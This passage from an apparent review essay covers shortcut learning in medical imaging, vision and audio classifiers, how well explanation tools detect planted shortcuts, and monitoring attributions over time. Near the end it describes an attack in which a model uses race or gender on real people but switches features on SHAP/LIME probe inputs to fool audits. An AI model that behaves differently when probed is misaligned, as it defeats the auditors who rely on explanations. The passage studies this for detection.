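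The cue was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. The pooled AUC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in roughly three quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right, and about half of the rest by chance. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule has an AUC of 0.861, but they added this check only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

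The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, both lower than its 0.815 at Indiana. The pooled score of 0.931 was higher because it also reflected the network's ability to tell the two hospitals apart, so the fall to 0.815 does not mean that the network read the Indiana X-rays less well. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed the inflated score before any shift.

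A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. This showed that the cue was available to the pneumonia network, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases.

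| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks performed better at familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. The improvement at the familiar hospitals was well beyond chance, but the Indiana figures are uncertain because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

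A model can learn shortcuts even when all its data comes from one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart perfectly. The emergency department's files also had black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the type of scanner as a cue. A held-out test from the same hospital would not expose this.

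### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. Researchers quoted by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) call this worst-case confounding.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Their positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from NIH. The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap remained when the researchers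 counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different label meanings did not explain it. The researchers had expected models trained on the Spanish data to do better, because both classes came from one region, but those models failed on the other dataset in the same way.

The external test showed that the model had a problem but didn't identify the cause. Attribution maps suggested possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters or tokens that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. These changes were significantly larger than those from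 swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model could rely on positioning and keep part of its score. Networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals, and either may be linked to COVID-19 status. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

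Later studies support the general finding. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* retested published designs on data from several hospitals, and its results contradicted the original reports, many of which gave AUCs above 0.90.

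### Medical questions answered without the image

Newer systems accept both images and text, and developers often compare them on multiple-choice questions about medical images. A simple behavioural test is to delete the image and ask the question again. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on some of that year's leading models, using questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

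| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Some of this is legitimate, since the questions describe the patient's history and a good doctor would use it. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. The model had therefore been using a cue in the original set of options, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without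 the image because it usually declined to answer.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks without the images, with medical benchmarks at the upper end of the range. The models often described the missing images in detail. Telling them that the image was missing and asking them to guess lowered their accuracy in most categories, so developers who screen questions this way will underestimate how many a model can answer from text. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

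These results show that much of a benchmark score may not require the image, but they are weaker evidence of what a model does when it has one. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes that a high text-only score does not show that a model uses the text when the image is available. The model may normally read the image and fall back on the text only when the image is missing, much as a network's backup components take over after an ablation.

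Swapping the image avoids this difficulty because the model still gets an image. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions so that an option that had been wrong became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers treat as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers, and at most about 17% of those could now be right. GPT-5 must therefore have used the image on many of these questions, even if not reliably.

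Researchers can also remove one suspected cue and leave everything else in place. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 306 questions whose correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they rewrote the options to remove this difference and kept the image, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models also chose the rewritten wrong options 9.47 points more often, which suggests that they had been using length, rather than just finding the new wording harder. Across the study's six datasets, 13 open-model configurations averaged 62.63% with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options.

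A more direct test of visual evidence erases only the lesion from the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) gives results for MedScope-4B, a small model built for that research. The model reported a lesion in 9.6% of images after erasure and in 7.6% of images that had never contained one. Its answers therefore depended on the lesion in most cases, which a test that removes the whole image could not have shown.

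Benchmark designers can remove some of the cues beforehand. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, has balanced yes/no answers and spreads the correct options evenly over the answer positions. Text-only accuracy on it is 5.1 points above chance. Asadi and colleagues instead discarded every question that any of the compared models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably leaves questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

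### A cue that people cannot see

Some cues are invisible, unlike a side marker or a long answer option, which anyone can see once they know to look for it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. A simple linear classifier given only those numbers could identify the picture's compression settings and details of the camera, such as its make, with accuracy well above chance.

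This is probably because people photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Traces of the camera in an image therefore give some information about its subject, and a network that learns to use them makes fewer errors in training.

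An encoder can carry this information without its affecting the final answer, so the researchers tested for both. They recognised each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one condition, pictures of the correct class had the same processing as the test picture and all the others had different processing. In the other condition, they reversed this. Any difference in accuracy between the two conditions,

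Δ = |accuracy when the correct class matches − accuracy when the other classes match|,

must come from the processing, since the subjects are the same. The difference was larger for encoders trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, where the link between compression and subject is weaker.

The researchers then created the link between compression and class artificially by giving each ImageNet class its own compression setting with a chosen probability. When the link was strong, networks did better on test pictures with the same link but worse on ordinary ones. Natural links are much weaker. In ImageNet-1k, the association is 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network trained on that dataset is only mildly sensitive to compression.

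Blurring pictures and altering or removing their colours during training reduced this sensitivity and raised one network's accuracy on sketches of familiar objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. The same alterations also discourage a network from relying on ordinary colour and texture, which may explain some of that gain.

Attribution maps are poorly suited to finding such cues because they show where the evidence lies, and compression leaves traces everywhere, including on the object itself. Zech and colleagues found the same problem with cues that identify hospitals. They divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A map centred on the lungs could therefore come from a network that was recognising the hospital.

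### How the cases came to light

In both X-ray studies, the researchers suspected a problem and tested the models on another hospital's data. The image-removal tests used existing data with the images deleted. Known cases were found because someone looked for a shortcut or a system failed, so they can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are. Nobody knows how many systems have never been examined, or how many audits found nothing and were not published.

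Most of the X-ray models were also research models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the University of Washington team had to recreate the COVID-19 models because their developers had published instructions rather than the trained networks. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. The studies are therefore good evidence of what standard methods learn from real hospital data, but they provide little evidence that the models harmed patients.

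Even in a well-studied case, researchers infer what the model based its decisions on. Swapping a side marker shows that the model's output depended on the marker in those images, but not how much of its overall score came from markers. None of these studies followed a model whose reasons changed while it was in use. Detecting such a change would require regular measurements.

### Monitoring attributions in production

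An operator can make such measurements by tracking feature attributions alongside accuracy. The operator runs an attribution method on a reference sample, such as the training data, and averages the results to rank the features by importance. Software then repeats the calculation on each new batch of inputs and sends an alert if the ranking, or the share of attribution in the top few features, changes by more than a set amount. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers for the new inputs, which is useful when those answers arrive late. A bank, for example, may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent.

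Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how attributions change on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of payment transactions. The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 354,324 transactions and applied it unchanged to four later periods of 59,054 each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted in each period, but statistical tests found no change in how the features related to fraud.

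| Measure | First later period | Last later period |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (combines missed frauds and false alarms; higher is better) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Share of attribution in the top five features | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Effective number of features used | 206 | 222 |
| Relative score change after replacing the top five features with typical values | 0.0349 | 0.0317 |

The attributions changed little between neighbouring periods (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.83), even though detection became clearly worse. This is the reverse of a score staying flat while the reasons change. An operator who watched only the attributions might have missed the decline.

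The last row of the table shows fidelity, Ozechi's term for how far the top features account for the model's output. Ozechi argues that operators should monitor fidelity separately, because it fell by 9.1% while the ranking stayed similar. But as Ozechi acknowledges, accuracy fell over the same period, so ordinary monitoring could also have detected the problem. The top five features' share of attribution also fell slightly, so part of the drop in fidelity may mean that the output depended on more features, rather than that the explanations became less accurate.

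The correlations were below 1 only because the inputs differed. An alert set at 0.85 would have gone off at every comparison, even though the model never changed.

A stable ranking does make a broad reordering of the features unlikely, provided the attribution method is accurate. It says much less about any one feature. The rank correlation for n features is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places each feature moves. If the most important of 376 features changed places with the least important and nothing else moved, ρ would still be 0.97. One cue could therefore replace another completely and lower the correlation far less than ordinary drift did in Ozechi's data. Tracking the top features individually would catch this particular change.

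Stable attributions also don't rule out a shortcut that was there from the start, or a change in how the model combines the same features. The attribution method may miss a cue altogether, and researchers can check for this only when they know the true cue, as in experiments with planted shortcuts.

Image models have no fixed list of features to rank, so an operator needs some summary of each map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used

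E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

A value of 1 means that the map favours the chest no more than the rest of the image. The researchers trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the convolutional network, the average value over all findings barely changed between hospitals. Yet the maps were less concentrated on the chest than at NIH for five of the six findings that could be compared at Stanford, and for four of ten in Hanoi. The average hid these shifts because the mix of findings differed between hospitals.

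The maps were also poor at identifying mistakes. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false, but the convolutional network's typical E was about 1.6 for both true and false findings. Adding E to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding E made the convolutional network's detector worse, because higher E went with fewer errors in Hanoi but slightly more at NIH.

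The clearest failure at the new hospitals was in the decision thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network still did well at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the threshold set at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of the patients with fluid, down from 42.4% at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend using labelled cases from a new hospital to reset the thresholds and confidence scores, rather than to calibrate checks based on attribution maps.

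## Planted shortcuts: whether explanation tools reveal them

Explanations of an ordinary model are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. If an attribution map of a pneumonia detector highlights the lungs, the detector may be using the lungs, or the map may have missed another cue, such as the type of scanner. Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial cue to the training examples of one class, train a model on the altered dataset, and confirm that the cue changes the model's answers. They then know what a correct explanation should show. They can also train a second model on clean data to see whether a tool reports a shortcut that this model does not use.

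### Four kinds of tool

The simplest *feature attribution* method for images is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

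*Concept activation* measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that a person has chosen, such as a hospital tag. The person collects images with and without tags, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets. This gives a direction v in the space of activations that stands for "tag". The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

S = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v,

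which is large if the score rises quickly as the activations move in the tag direction. TCAV is a widely used tool of this kind.

*Training-example ranking* estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if a training example were given more weight in training. If the top-ranked examples for a tagged image all have tags too, the model may be relying on the tag.

*Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) sorts attribution maps into clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the four strategies for recognising horses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps. Software produces a map h for every image and scores the similarity of each pair, for example with

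s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the maps become more different. It then uses the pattern of similarities to reduce each map to a few numbers, and clusters those. A person looks at the clusters and decides which of them reflect a shortcut.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested feature attribution, concept activation and training-example ranking. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers paired each cue with only one class, for example by pasting the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

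They checked each model with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class.

They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

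The spurious score is a behavioural test that requires no explanation tool. If a developer suspects a tag and can paste it onto other images, counting the changed answers is more direct than reading an attribution map. But the developer has to know about the tag first, so an explanation tool would be most valuable if it could reveal a cue nobody had suspected.

Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of reliability:

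- *Known-cue detection* compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares a spurious model's explanation of an image without the cue with a normal model's explanation of the same image. A high value is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
- *False alarm* compares a normal model's explanation of an image containing the cue with a spurious model's explanation of it. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks spurious.

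A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one. For attribution maps, the researchers used a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of average scores across the three tasks. "Gradient methods" are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

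| Measure | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Normal model against ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | – | – |

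On tagged images, the maps of spurious models highlighted the tag, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps did much worse on blur, even though the spurious score showed that the models relied on it just as heavily.

The false alarms are a serious problem because, on the dog task, the maps highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the model used it. With the three gradient methods, the spurious models' maps scored 0.71, 0.76 and 0.79 against the ideal map, while the normal models' maps scored 0.76, 0.73 and 0.77. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, where spurious models scored 0.65–0.67 and normal models 0.46–0.56. A highlighted tag is a reason to run a behavioural test, but it does not prove that the model relies on the tag. The same caution applies to the planted tokens in Dhayalkar's fine-tuning experiment.

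Concept activation was less prone to false alarms. When the researchers tested for each cue, it detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with blur. When a model relied on any of the three cues, a larger share of the top examples in training-example ranking contained that cue, but a larger share also came from the test image's own class. People often take a high share of same-class examples as a sign of a sound model, so this tool could increase their confidence in a flawed one.

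### When nobody knows the cue

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these tools reliably detects a shortcut the user does not already know about. Part of their evidence is the cause-for-concern measure, which is meant to represent a developer who sees only images without the cue, but this measure supports the conclusion less well than they suggest.

The three gradient methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42 on this measure. By the rule of thumb Adebayo and colleagues use, that is mostly weak similarity, so the spurious and normal models had rather different maps even on clean images. However, the researchers don't report how similar the maps of two normal models are, which makes the difference hard to interpret. A score of 0.4 would be a clear warning if two normal models typically scored 0.9, but uninformative if they also scored 0.4. Guided Backprop's higher scores fit the researchers'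 conclusion better, but they also mention earlier findings that methods of this type respond little to a network's later layers, so its maps may look alike for almost any two models.

However, a difference between maps helps only someone who has a normal model to compare with, and a developer checking a single model usually doesn't. The measure also leaves out an easier case, where the held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data and so contains tagged X-rays, just as the horse photographs contained copyright tags. A developer might then notice the tag in a map without having suspected it.

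The evidence from concept activation has a similar weakness. The researchers compared spurious and normal models on ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, and found no statistically significant difference, but a test on so few concepts could easily miss one. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to propose them. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

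The user study is more direct evidence because it measured what people concluded from the explanations. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, ranked training examples or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

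| Tool | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group that was unaware of the cues rejected the spurious models. Even among participants who knew about the cues, only the group shown TCAV scores gave the models a median rating below the midpoint. This is good evidence that the tools did not lead people to the right decision.

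But the explanations had some effect. Participants who were not warned about cues gave spurious models a median rating of 3 with any of the three tools, compared with 4 when they saw only predictions, and these differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated spurious models a point lower than normal ones. Ranked training examples lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests that participants became more doubtful in general rather than detecting the problem. One-point differences are hard to interpret, because participants who knew about the cues but saw only predictions rated the spurious model a point *higher* than the normal one. The study shows that the tools were inadequate for deciding whether to use a model, but it does not rule out that they gave people some hint of a problem.

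### Naming shortcuts in sound

A newer approach combines many explanations and turns them into words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a pipeline for classifiers that recognise sounds. It works as follows:

1. Divide a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations of them, and measure how the classifier's output changes.
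2. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips from each class, and ask for five concepts that recur in that class and not in others.
5. Keep a concept only if it comes up independently for at least three of the six audio-language models.

The researchers used pairs of sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair they trained two classifiers, for example one on applause clips that also contained laughter and another on applause clips without it. They tested the first classifier on both kinds of clip and concluded that it had learned the shortcut if it did significantly better when laughter was present. The table shows that classifier's recall (the average of its success on the target sound and on all other sounds) and the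 concept that the pipeline found for the accompanying sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with accompanying sound | Recall without it | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

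The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts without anyone specifying what to look for. It described the fourth, wind, only vaguely, though someone listening to the selected segments might have recognised it. Wind often continues under birdsong, so silencing moments of a clip may not separate the two, much as an attribution map cannot separate a blur from the picture it covers. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, gave the expected concept in every case when used alone, but the researchers could identify it as the best only after seeing the results.

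The pipeline did not report the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use. This is the most useful check for false alarms, because the clock was present in the clips. The pipeline also raised no false alarms about the accompanying sounds for classifiers trained on clips without them, but this is weaker evidence. It did return some odd concepts, including "Beep" and "Explosion" for applause and "Sneezing" for dogs. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" and "Sneezing" to mishearing by the audio-language models, and "Beep" to music that the masking had cut short. A developer who did not know the true cues would have to check each of these with a behavioural test.

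These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the test was easier. The pipeline examined clips that contained the cue and combined 30 of them for each class, and most of the cues had everyday names. Five pairs of sounds are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Complex cues and rare groups

SpRAy likewise looks for patterns across many explanations, but Delzer and Bender found that it works well only for simple cues. In four of their five image tasks, they made the cue match the class in 98% of images in at least one class. They used only 1,000 images for training and validation, so some combinations of class and cue had just ten examples. This is a realistic problem in medicine, where data are often scarce.

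A network trained on the simplest task, telling dark squares from bright ones, scored 97.5% on its validation images but 51.1% on a test set in which background brightness no longer correlated with the class. The researchers then used SpRAy to sort images by the cue they contained. The table shows how many images in each group had the correct label, from the worst group to the best.

| Task | Cue | Correct labels in SpRAy's groups |
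|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 82–100% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20–99% in one version, no usable groups in the other |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colours typical of a hospital | 65–100% in one version, usable for only one class in the other |
| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | No usable groups |

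The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy became known for finding a copyright tag. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas this watermark appeared in every image and varied in boldness. Ten faces in the data were not smiling and had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in that group, and only six belonged there.

Even these results needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They also had to try different network layers, and for the squares, an intermediate layer worked better than the second-to-last. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

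SpRAy also grouped images by patterns the researchers had not intended. In the tissue task, it grouped images with a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to appear in only one class. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they needed groups based on the chosen cue. The groupings may still be useful to someone looking for unknown shortcuts, although the researchers did not test whether the networks relied on either pattern.

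SpRAy's clusters of maps also do not show which parts of the image belong to a shortcut. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They train two more models, one to predict a suspected attribute such as gender and one to do the original task on data balanced for that attribute. They rank the regions of each model's map by importance. They then use the balanced model's ranking to predict the other two rankings, subtract those predictions, and correlate what is left. A high correlation suggests that the original model relies on the same regions as the attribute model for reasons unrelated to the task. Clustering the results showed several shortcut patterns within a single dataset, which an average map would have blended together. The method still requires someone to suspect the attribute beforehand.

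### Using explanations to correct a model

Explanations did better in Delzer and Bender's study as a way to fix models. They compared three explanation-based methods with two others, one that retrains the network's last layer on balanced data and one that gives more weight to groups with high loss. When the methods that needed group labels had the correct ones, an explanation-based method had the highest average accuracy across groups on eight of the nine datasets.

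The most consistent method was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has also changed. If a face still isn't smiling but its watermark has become bolder, the model has been relying on the watermark. The altered image then goes into the training data with its original label. On the squares, the method raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. On one version of the tissue task, the accuracy stayed at 75.4%.

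This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher, in place of a human expert. That network had information that in practice would require an expert's time. The other methods needed group labels, and they usually did worse with labels from SpRAy than with correct ones. For example, one explanation-based method reached 68.7% on the smiling task with correct labels but 57.0% with SpRAy's. The results are also noisy, since each of the rarest groups had only two validation images.

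Altered images of this kind combine an explanation with a behavioural test. People can use them to find a possible cue without naming it in advance, and they show that changing the image changes the answer. The method requires an image generator that can vary the cue and someone who notices what has changed.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

A planted shortcut usually makes two models differ greatly. Equally accurate models trained in the ordinary way may differ less, and Apicella and colleagues could not tell from comparing attributions which differences were real. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) looked for a way to check whether such differences are real without knowing the models' true reasons.

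The researchers trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and another 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. Then they explained the predictions with two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. When two models had different top features, the researchers shifted the features one at a time to test whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did.

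With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. In 76% of those cases for houses and 66% for wine, the models' responses did not match the difference in their explanations. A match required two conditions. If each held independently half the time, 75% of cases would fail by chance, so SHAP did little or no better than that. With LIME, the top features almost never differed. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the models shared a dominant feature or LIME hid the differences between them.

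They suggest that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method. But a mismatch can occur even when SHAP has been calculated correctly. SHAP compares the prediction with the model's average output and divides the difference among the features. It is not designed to measure how strongly the model responds to a small shift.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how large this gap can be. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

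Σ attributions = f(x) − E[f(baseline)].

It is *linear* if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model f has one feature, with input x = 1, baseline 0, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1, however f behaves around the input. The function may rise steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond. It may reach 1 at x = 0.5 and then stay flat, so that small changes around the input have no effect. Or it may rise to 2 and be falling at x = 1, so that increasing the feature lowers the output. Conversely, two models that have the same output at x = 1 and are flat around it have different attributions if their outputs differ at the baseline.

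Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a test that can err in two ways. It can miss a feature that the model is sensitive to near the input, or report a feature that the model is not sensitive to there. Someone who ignores the attribution and reports sensitivity with probability p will be right with probability p when the model is sensitive and 1 − p when it is not. Their theorem shows that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination of these two probabilities, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks.

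This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still do better than guessing for some trained networks, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. Under the theorem, an attribution can still show that two models differ, as Thackshanaramana noted of SHAP, though the difference may lie near the baseline, far from the case in question. For a specific question, such as whether a watermark affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the outputs, which is a behavioural test.

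Someone can hide a model's reasons by changing how it behaves on unusual inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues recreated such an attack in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). The model uses race or gender for real people but switches to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generates. Its decisions about real people stay almost the same, but SHAP or LIME attributes them to the harmless feature.

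A proposed check called AXE scores an explanation by how well the features it marks as important predict the model's answers. For each case, AXE finds other real cases with similar values of those features and uses the model's answers there to predict its answer in the original case. On lending data, the explanation that marked the protected feature as important scored 1.00, and the one that marked the harmless feature scored 0.68. AXE ranked the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons, while two measures based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven of them.

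AXE resists the attack because it uses only real cases, but for the same reason it cannot tell apart two cues that always match in the data. Separating them requires artificial inputs, which the attack exploits. AXE also scores only the explanations it is given and does not discover new cues. These models were an easy case because a single feature determined their answers.

A further theorem concerns rankings of correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking cannot have all three of the following properties if good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders:

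- *Faithful*: the ranking follows the model's own attributions.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order.

To prove this, suppose one lending model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second.

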